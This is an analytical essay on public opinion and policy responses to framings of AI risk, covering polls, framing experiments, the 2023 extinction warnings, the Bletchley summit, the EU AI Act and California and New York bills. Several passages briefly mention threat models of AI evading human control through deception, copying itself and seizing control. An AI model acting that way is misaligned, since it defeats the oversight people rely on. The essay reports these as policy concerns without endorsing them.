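Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to separate these harms. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 American adults about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. This method, maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can rate everything as important.

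Jobs was the highest-scoring theme on average, and children also scored very well. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-to-last in most population groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more readily with things that touch their own lives. A simpler explanation is that most people think extinction is unlikely, as other surveys cited in the paper suggest. Campaigners would need to know which explanation is right, because better storytelling might help if people are avoiding the idea, but people who have considered it and don't believe it need evidence.

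*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is hard to reconcile with the psychological account because it did affect public opinion. The paper's explanation is that people still remembered the destruction of Hiroshima and many other cities in the Second World War. By that reasoning, warnings about AI would have little effect until after a visible disaster.

The ranking is also easy to read too much into. The test had no control group and didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, so even the lowest-scoring messages might persuade some people and the highest-scoring might persuade few. Three messages are a small sample of a theme, and one unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental-health average. The researchers are advocates who accept that the danger of extinction is real but had already concluded that messages about it fail, which may have affected how they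 wrote those messages.

Jobs, the winning theme, fits none of the three frames for restraint. A worker replaced by software has usually lost no legal right, faces no threat to survival, and may not think anyone has done wrong. People in the focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Children may be a more useful theme for a campaign that wants a law. All the messages about children did about equally well, so their success didn't depend on particular wording, and parents can identify the company that made the product.

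### After the warnings of September 2026

An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026 suggests that this order held for jobs and extinction after company heads gave public warnings in September. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, published by the New Hampshire news outlet The Pulse of NH, reports the share of Americans who saw a high risk of each of five harms from AI: the hacking of secure computer systems (73%), the elimination of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%), economic inequality (54%) and human extinction (33%). The poll retests only part of the 2025 result, because it left out harm to children and ranked worries rather than messages.

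Pollsters' wording matters a good deal here, because people can be concerned about something that they don't consider a high risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. A campaigner could quote that figure and a lobbyist a much lower one, 33%, and both would be reporting polls accurately.

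Some survey results stay the same when the wording changes. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys. When a question offered a middle answer, many people took it, but in every survey more people were negative than positive. In one by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it, which is closer to the companies' talk of "pacing" than to a general halt.

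### Testing justice and rights

There is less experimental evidence about the rights frame. The nearest test is in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) by the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to talk about social issues. It draws on survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, along with interviews and focus groups. In the experiments, participants read a short message, or none, and then answered questions about AI and bias.

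In the FrameWorks Institute's experiments, an appeal to justice helped people see that biased AI harms poor and non-white communities. Comparing AI to an amplifier of society's biases taught people that its results aren't inherently objective, but only marginally increased their understanding that it can harm people of colour. The institute also drafted appeals to civil rights and human rights for its focus groups, but recommended the appeal to justice. The experiments mainly show that framing can improve people's understanding of bias, which is not the same as support for a particular law.

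The focus groups, with 36 members in all, discussed examples from policing, health insurance and child welfare, and their conversation moved from AI as an existential threat to preventing harm. Telling people that AI finds patterns in data and isn't conscious also calmed fears of a takeover. That reassurance may be misplaced, since people who warn of extinction generally don't think an AI system has to be conscious to be dangerous. Hoes and Gilardi had looked for talk of extinction displacing concern about present harms, but in these groups, if anything, concern about present harms displaced talk of extinction.

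The institute also found that people tend to blame harm on individual bad actors and overlook the companies that build the technology. Quinnipiac's respondents were likewise more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Voters who blame individuals will probably want to punish users, and may not see why the law should regulate developers.

Of the issues that rights campaigners raise, privacy has the most public support. Fox News's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported an April 2026 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which 63% thought that AI hurt privacy and 56% that it hurt job creation. The race frame appeals to concern for American competitiveness, the only item in the poll on which more voters thought AI helped (38%) than hurt (32%).

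### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes a field experiment that tested frames on politicians. In late 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 U.S. state legislative offices.

The email had six versions. Half used an economic and geopolitical frame and half an ethical and social one. Within each frame, the email contained a story, expert information, or only background on the think tank, which served as the control. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

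Engagement meant clicking on a link to a story or fact sheet, or signing up for or attending a webinar on AI. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. According to Schiff and Schiff, the two frames did equally well regardless of party. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more overall, while the emails had a larger effect in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

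These percentages are relative. If 5% of offices had clicked on the control email, a 34% increase would bring the figure to just under 7%. The click may also have come from an assistant, and an office that opens a fact sheet on discrimination may still oppose bills on the subject. Still, the result is evidence against the common assumption that politicians listen only to economic arguments. None of the six emails used the existential-threat frame, so the experiment did not test its effect.

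### Who leads Congress?

Experiments can show that a message gets attention, but not whether public concern normally reaches politicians. To study this, Schiff used 4.9 million public messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 AI messages from members of Congress, and *New York Times* articles on AI, all from 2017 to 2019. One method, vector autoregression, predicted each group's activity in a given week from all the groups' activity in the previous two weeks. If the public's earlier messages help predict what Congress posts, but not the reverse, then the public leads.

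By this test, the public led Congress on AI in general and accounted for 9 to 10% of the variation in congressional attention. The public also led on messages about innovation, but not on those about ethics or competition with China. A simpler analysis, which compared public and congressional messages within the same week, gave similar results. The table shows how many more messages Congress posted when the public's messages rose by one standard deviation, a typical week-to-week swing. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no connection.

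| Subject of the messages | Average congressional messages per week | Extra messages | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

These results don't show that Congress ignored the public's ethical worries. The estimate for ethics is 13%, and with only two congressional messages a week, a modest effect would be hard to tell from noise. Congress was also becoming interested in ethics without much prompting from the public. In three years, the ethics frame grew from almost none of Congress's AI messages to about half, but only from 5 or 6% of public messages to 8%. Members may have taken the frame from journalists, academics or campaign groups.

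People who post with the hashtag #AI are not representative of voters, and they are probably more enthusiastic about technology than most. Schiff also warns that the results don't prove causation. If a scandal prompts the public to post one week and a senator the next, the public will appear to have influenced the senator, though both were reacting to the scandal.

### When a frame divides the parties

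A politician who pays attention to an issue may still vote against acting on it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied votes on AI bills and surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, about 2% of those they contacted. Asked to choose between two views, 73% said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and the rest said that the risks would not be too difficult to address. The parties hardly differed on this (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans), but 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight.

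Their most instructive case is from Idaho, where in 2019 legislators debated a bill on the software that courts use to judge the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents denied this or called it theoretical, and the bill narrowly passed its House committee. The bill's Republican sponsor then emphasised transparency, arguing that nobody could know how much weight the software gave to each factor. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

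The sponsor's side changed the bill as well as its framing. The original version required proof that the software was free of bias, and the final version required only that the public could inspect how it worked. Opponents might have accepted the weaker bill however it was framed, so the better frame may not have won the votes.

The same difficulty arises in Illinois. In 2019 legislators of both parties backed a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later some Republicans opposed an amendment that would make certain employers report the race of applicants to the state. The debate had moved from transparency to discrimination, but the new rule also placed a greater burden on employers.

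Colorado offers better evidence that bipartisan support depends on more than how strict a bill is. In 2021 a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. In 2022 a bill that paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools won Republican support, although it was strict and its supporters cited racial discrimination among their arguments. Jacobson and colleagues point to the witnesses. Six academics supported the facial-recognition bill, and none had appeared at the insurance hearings, where civil-rights and consumer groups had argued against the insurance industry. Another possibility is that Republicans are more suspicious of police cameras than of insurers' pricing formulas.

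Five bills are too few to show how often a frame sinks a proposal, especially as the researchers chose only bills that became law. But later polls do fit their warning that AI would become more partisan. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In the October poll by ABC and its partners, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, while majorities of both parties saw a high risk to jobs. A campaigner who needs votes from both parties would therefore do better to talk about jobs than extinction, provided there is a bill that the jobs argument fits.

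### From a changed opinion to a changed vote

A frame can change a voter's opinion without giving a politician any reason to act on it. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The Quinnipiac poll found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, but a senator can oppose those standards at little electoral risk if most of these supporters vote on other issues, such as food prices. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public cares little about an issue, officials and organised interests largely decide the policy. A frame that made AI matter more to a few voters might therefore affect policy more than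 one that made many voters slightly more worried.

Effects that researchers measure minutes after participants read a message may also fade by the next election, and by then voters will have heard opposing arguments. None of the voter experiments described here measured how participants voted.

Experiments with legislators can measure effects closer to the actual vote. In *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, a Niskanen Center interview, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators in a Southern state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random for each legislator, to see how the information changed their positions. The same design could test frames, with some legislators hearing that an AI bill prevents discrimination and others that it prevents catastrophe. Campaign groups already brief parliamentarians about AI, but the politicians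 who agree to meet them may already have been sympathetic.

Legislators who favor regulating AI may still pass very few laws. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, 65% of state legislators said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. State legislatures considered about 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, but the researchers found only five that became law and regulated AI.

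## Did the extinction warnings of 2023 change government policy?

In the spring of 2023 AI researchers and company heads issued two public warnings, about ten weeks apart, that AI could escape human control or destroy humanity. Several governments had already set out their plans for AI, so their plans can be compared with what they did next. The comparison can't fully isolate the warnings' effect, because ministers were already facing questions about ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022.

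### A letter and a sentence

The first warning was an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. They asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. They also called for dedicated AI regulators, tracking of very capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks, audits, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

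The letter mixed different framings of AI risk, warning of propaganda and job losses as well as the loss of control of civilisation. Its first footnote listed critics of present-day language models next to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence.

The second warning was a single sentence, published by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) on 30 May. It said the world should make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though none of them had backed the pause. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The center explained on its *Statement on AI Risk* page that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks,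 and that a short statement would show them how many others shared their concern.

In Entman's terms, the letter included a problem, a cause and a remedy, while the statement included only a problem. This made the statement easy to sign and just as easy for officials to repeat. By the end of October, the British prime minister, his deputy and the president of the European Commission had all repeated it almost word for word, which did not commit them to any particular action.

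Nobody observed the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter called for. When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) reported that since the letter, the EU had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings, and the White House had called emergency meetings. The institute came close to claiming that the letter caused these developments, but did not. In the same press release, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained of "photo opportunities" and said that no new laws had passed.

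### Britain before and after

The UK government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), on 29 March, a week after the date on the pause letter. It did not intend to legislate at first. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, in their own fields. The government also planned a central team to watch for risks that no single regulator covered, and it listed "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" among them.

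A white paper takes months to get through Whitehall, so the letter can't be the source of those words. Expert advice is a likelier source. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival, welcomed the passage and pointed out that the white paper cited its researchers' work. The existential-threat framing had therefore entered official language, in a technical box deep in the document, before either warning could have had any effect.

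On 24 April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The stated aims were growth, "sovereign" national capability and wide use of safe and reliable models, and the money would go on computing infrastructure and public service procurement. On 24 May, six days before the extinction statement came out, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed.

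On 7 June, eight days after the statement, the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* announced a meeting on AI safety for the autumn and referred to the experts' warning of the previous week. By 18 June the taskforce had shifted its emphasis to safety. According to the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, its main task in the coming months was safety research for the summit, and AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models. Hogarth, the investor who was to lead it, had argued in the *Financial Times* in April for slowing the race to build "God-like AI".

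Sunak (2023) fully adopted the frame on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, where he quoted the extinction statement in full and announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never materialise. A UK government analysis of AI's possible future similarly found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, and reported that many experts considered one highly unlikely.

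Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, uses theories of how ideas affect policy to conclude that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The dates mostly fit this conclusion. The wording fits even better, because the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is distinctive and Sunak named its source.

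Some of the evidence suggests the warnings had less influence, though. Officials had probably begun planning before the extinction statement appeared, because eight days is very little time to conceive an international summit and collect endorsements from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Palantir. The pause letter had more time to influence them, but so did GPT-4, released the same month, and the companies' own conversations with Sunak. The prime minister also copied a description of the problem, but his remedy, a public body that examines models, resembles a proposal in *Why and how government should monitor AI development*, by Jess Whittlestone and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, which the white paper had already cited. As in Kingdon's account, specialists had a proposal ready, and the alarm gave ministers a reason to adopt it.

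The government also had reasons of its own. Britain ranked a distant third in AI behind the United States and China, and ministers wanted to show that leaving the EU let them act faster. The summit announcement promoted OpenAI's and Anthropic's new London offices and Palantir's choice of Britain for its European AI headquarters. In October, Sunak told his audience that leading on safe AI would attract jobs and investment. This was unlike Britain's campaign against the slave trade, in which the government accepted heavy losses for an idea. The money was also mostly old. The £100 million that Sunak called more funding for AI safety than any other country's had been announced in April for "sovereign" capability and adoption.

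British law did not change. Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand. He used the existential-threat frame but treated uncertainty about AI as the reason to wait, while campaigners treat it as the reason to act early.

### Bletchley Park

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. China attended, along with countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia that did not usually take part in such talks. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, "even catastrophic", harm. The declaration mentioned problems of control but not extinction.

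According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by the American think tank CSIS, delegates discussed four kinds of risk: misuse, unexpected capabilities, "rogue AI", and the effects of AI's spread through society. They concluded that existing systems were fairly easy to control and posed no existential risk, and they agreed to define which decisions people should never hand over to an AI system. Although warnings of extinction had helped bring the delegates to the summit, they treated extinction as a question for later.

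The Bletchley Park summit also gave advocates of the rights frame a chance to make their case. Civil society groups, most of them uninvited, met at the British Library instead. The Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, described complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden" focus on hypothetical risks. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, went to the US embassy in London and asked whether an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat. She was applying the emotive word "existential" to the harm done to one person, which is easier than arguing that extinction is impossible.

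The British case is strong for the first three of Keck and Sikkink's five stages. AI safety went onto the agenda, and both language and procedures changed. The institute outlasted the government that created it, further summits followed in Seoul and Paris, and Sunak's proposal for a scientific panel modelled on the one for climate change led to an international AI safety report chaired by Bengio. The fourth stage, policy, is mostly missing. Labour promised in 2024 to bind the makers of the most powerful models by law but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. *UK AI Governance at a Crossroads* (Unver and Odusola-Stevenson, 2025) found that Britain still relied on existing regulators.

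AI companies changed their conduct a little, and only voluntarily. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading companies had still not let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Late that year the British and American institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the public could use them, but neither institute had the power to require the tests or block a release.

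### Washington: one order, several frames

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. It used a Cold War statute, the Defense Production Act, to make companies report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was more than any model then on the market had used. They also had to share the results of safety tests. The order defined the models of concern by three dangers: help with making weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control through deception. Given these provisions, Druzin and colleagues, who want states to regulate against extinction, are too harsh when they say that the order fell far short because it dealt only with matters such as fraud, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs.

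The last of these directly addresses the existential-threat framing. The other two are security concerns that the Pentagon would recognise even if no letter had been published. The reporting threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, and CSIS points out that this was one of the few places where the sprawling order was specific.

Much of the rest belongs to the rights frame. Biden told agencies to address discrimination by algorithms in housing, federal benefits and criminal justice, and to protect privacy. These parts can be explained without the extinction warnings, because the White House had published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, before ChatGPT and both warnings.

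The reporting duty is the best evidence that the warnings influenced American policy. The pause letter had called for governments to track powerful systems and large pools of computing power, and the order required companies to report both. But policy specialists had been proposing to measure AI by computing power for some time, and the United States had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The letter may only have raised the priority of an existing idea.

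Biden's order changed policy, which nothing in Britain did, because it placed a legal duty on frontier companies. They had to inform the government, but the order did not let officials refuse permission for a model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department was still only proposing a rule to make the reporting routine.

### Brussels and Beijing

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a review of academic writing on AI existential risk, take this as a sign that the catastrophe narrative was shaping policy. The speech is weak evidence that the narrative caused policy to change, because the Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, member states had agreed by December 2022 to cover general-purpose AI, and the Parliament had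 adopted its position three months before the speech.

Bareis and colleagues give a better example. In 2024 the Commission appointed Bengio, who had signed both warnings, to chair one of the groups drafting a code of practice for general-purpose models. Someone who drafts the details of a rule can influence it in ways that a quotation in a speech can't. In the EU, the extinction warning thus reached official statements and, through Bengio, the drafting process.

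The effect of the warnings on China is harder to judge, because Chinese officials spoke of keeping AI under human control before the Western warnings appeared. A government expert committee included this aim in its 2021 ethical norms. President Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the phrase in October 2023, when it could have come from either the earlier norms or the Western warnings. "Control" in Chinese official usage also covers the state's control of information, and China's binding rules on generative AI, issued in 2023, concern content and data much more than the loss of human control over AI.

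More distinctive language came in September 2024, when China's national cybersecurity standards committee published a safety framework that warned of future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to take control from humans. That scenario resembles the writings of Western safety researchers, and Chinese scientists could have introduced it to officials. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the extinction statement. Zeng, who had led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, also signed the pause letter and briefed the UN Security Council in July 2023. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety series and called for "decisive action" to avoid catastrophe.

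The framework followed six months later. The timing suggests influence, but members of the standards committee could have found the same scenario in published papers. The framework was also voluntary. On present evidence, the loss-of-control warning in China reached the second stage through scientists who already advised the state.

### The reversal

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and three days later signed his own order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. On 10 and 11 February the third summit in the Bletchley series took place in Paris. President Macron's government had renamed it the AI Action Summit and used it to announce €109 billion of investment. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing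 declaration, and Britain complained that it contained too little about national security.

On 14 February Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June its American counterpart, set up in the week of the Bletchley summit, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

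Elections can explain the policy shift in Washington, but they explain it poorly in London, where the new governing party had promised a binding law and its predecessor had refused one. On those promises alone, Britain should have moved towards regulation in 2025. But the new government wanted growth and good relations with Trump, and the race frame suited both aims.

In Britain, the change affected research on bias more than research on extinction risks. The institute dropped bias, which Sunak had promised it would study along with the most extreme risks, but continued its research on loss of control. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for work on keeping advanced AI under control. This fits Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's observation that people accept threats to a nation more readily than threats to humankind. Research into dangerous capabilities could continue as national security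 work, unlike research into discrimination. Rights provisions did somewhat better in the United States, where the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules for federal agencies in April 2025 but still required testing and human oversight for uses of AI that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

Bareis and colleagues cite the alliance between Musk and Trump as perhaps the most striking case of existential-risk thinking combining with political power. The example is odd because, although Musk had signed the pause letter and called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, the president he helped elect abolished the one federal rule that responded to the warning.

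### Three state bills

California came closest to writing the existential-threat frame into law. The Center for AI Safety helped draft Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill's official analysis referred to harms from "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House of Representatives. Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

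Newsom objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models, even though smaller ones might be as dangerous, and ignored whether models were used in high-risk settings. He didn't deny that AI might cause a catastrophe. He then asked for advice from a group of experts co-led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, along those lines, and Newsom signed it a year after the veto.

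New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. As passed, it would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

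| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (signed 2025, with agreed amendments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write one and follow it | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
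| Power to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required | Not required |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Penalty | Up to a tenth of the cost of the training compute, for the gravest harms | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

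Supporters changed their argument for the bills as the duties in them shrank. In 2024 they asked California to prevent a catastrophe, but a year later they argued that the public should be able to see what companies were doing about that risk. Newsom presented the law as good for the industry as well as for safety. As with Idaho's bill on courtroom software, the weaker bill came with a milder justification, so it is impossible to tell which won the votes.

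Yet the existential-threat frame is still visible in the statute. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers harm from a model that evades the control of its developer or user, a provision that rights campaigners and consumer lawyers would not have needed.

Two large states passed binding laws without an accident to prompt them, which counts against the earlier prediction, drawn from Keck and Sikkink, that warnings of extinction would reach speeches but not binding law. The prediction does better on strictness, because every provision that could have stopped a company from releasing a model was dropped along the way. The remaining duties also required little new work from the largest companies. Sixteen firms had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish plans for handling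 severe risks, and Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, already had such a plan. The main change in conduct is that a company can no longer quietly drop its promise.

Some critics cited by Bareis and colleagues say that bills like SB 1047 have steered American debate towards speculative threats and away from present harms. California's legislative record in 2024 doesn't support this. In the weeks before vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills, including some on deepfakes and the disclosure of training data.

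### Was it ChatGPT?

A rival account is that the release of new AI models prompted the policy initiatives, and the warnings were a by-product. Ulnicane's *Governance fix* starts from the launch of ChatGPT when explaining the first international initiatives on generative AI, including the Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima process. The European University Institute describes the initiatives of autumn 2023 as a response to the rapid industrialisation of the technology. The timing supports this account, since the G7 leaders agreed on their process in May, before the extinction statement. Cheung's study traces the talk of existential threats itself to the release of the new models.

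Governments responded to ChatGPT differently, so the product alone doesn't explain their policies. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy and allowed it back a month later. China's internet regulator proposed rules in April on the content generative AI could produce. Britain held a summit about extreme risks. Each government used the institutions and advisers it already had, and only Britain's prime minister had discussed existential threats with company heads in May.

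Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that AI could end the human race, and in 2017 the Future of Life Institute published principles calling for advanced AI to be planned for with great care, which the pause letter later quoted. No government responded by founding a safety institute. Since such warnings had existed for years, ChatGPT better explains why governments acted in 2023. The warnings and the people who brought them to ministers better explain why Britain chose to test models for catastrophic capabilities instead of starting with privacy, as Italy did.

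## What has the language of rights put into law?

People who say that AI violates a right can usually go to an existing institution, whereas Britain had to found a new one before it could act on the extinction warning. Two courts ruled on such complaints in 2020 without needing a law about AI. In February, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a program that combined citizens' records to find likely welfare fraud, because it breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. In August, the English Court of Appeal held that police in South Wales had unlawfully scanned crowds with facial recognition.

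Campaigners who want a new law can also draft it quickly, because treaties and judgments supply much of the wording. But the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state interfere with privacy if a law permits it and the interference is necessary and proportionate. Objecting to face-scanning on privacy grounds therefore means accepting a debate about when it is proportionate, unlike calling it simply wrong. After losing in court, the South Wales police rewrote their rules and went back to using the cameras.

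### Two demands, from open letter to statute

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for "high-risk" ones such as hiring, schooling, credit and policing. In January 2021, before a draft existed, European Digital Rights (EDRi) and about sixty other organisations wrote to the European Commission asking for "red lines". That November, more than a hundred organisations signed a joint list of amendments. They wanted a ban on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features) in public places. They also wanted every organisation to assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before using it, and to publish the result.

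| Stage | Remote biometric identification in public places | Fundamental-rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Police may not use it live, with three exceptions | None |
| Campaigners, November 2021 | Nobody may use it, live or on recordings | Every user of a high-risk system, with publication |
| National governments, December 2022 | As in the proposal, with wider exceptions | None |
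| European Parliament, June 2023 | Nobody may use it live; police may search recordings for serious crimes with a court's permission | Nearly every user of a high-risk system, after consulting those affected |
| Final Act, 2024 | Police may not use it live, with three exceptions | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers |

The final exceptions let police look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and find suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use, and the country must already have a law permitting it. The Act allows police to search recordings under lighter conditions. It leaves shops and other private users to data-protection law, and it doesn't apply to national security.

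The EU's data-protection authorities sided with the campaigners and called for a general ban in June 2021. Parliament also voted for a ban on live use, after conservative members failed to restore the police exceptions. National governments resisted, and Council documents described in 2025 by Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, showed France leading the effort to widen the exceptions. The governments mostly won, and the final text is much closer to the Commission's first draft than to the campaigners' letter. It is unclear whether the letter influenced even that draft, since a leaked paper shows the Commission was considering a temporary ban on facial recognition in January 2020.

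Hungary's parliament tested the ban in March 2025 when it barred Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attendance was a petty offence, not one of the serious crimes listed in the Act. Lawyers disagreed over whether submitting still photographs to a database counts as "live" identification. The march went ahead in June with a very large crowd, and the police later said they would not penalise those who took part.

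The impact assessment is better evidence that the rights frame changed the law. The Commission's draft and the governments' text both left it out, and Parliament added it after campaigners had asked for it in similar terms. More than a hundred academics appealed for it in September 2023, during the final negotiations. Business groups objected that companies already had to assess risks to personal data, and the negotiators narrowed the duty. Private employers that use AI to rank job applicants do not have to write an assessment. Police forces do, but their entries go into a part of the EU's database that the public cannot see.

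### General-purpose models came in by another door

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by use, so models with many uses did not clearly fit. Governments began adding such models to the text late that year, and Parliament wrote specific duties for them after ChatGPT's release.

American companies wanted the duties to fall on whoever put a model to a risky use. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. European companies talked more about competition. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from firms such as Siemens and Airbus, warned in an open letter that Parliament's version would damage Europe's competitiveness. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for the models instead of binding rules. France and Germany each had a national company to protect,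 Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister.

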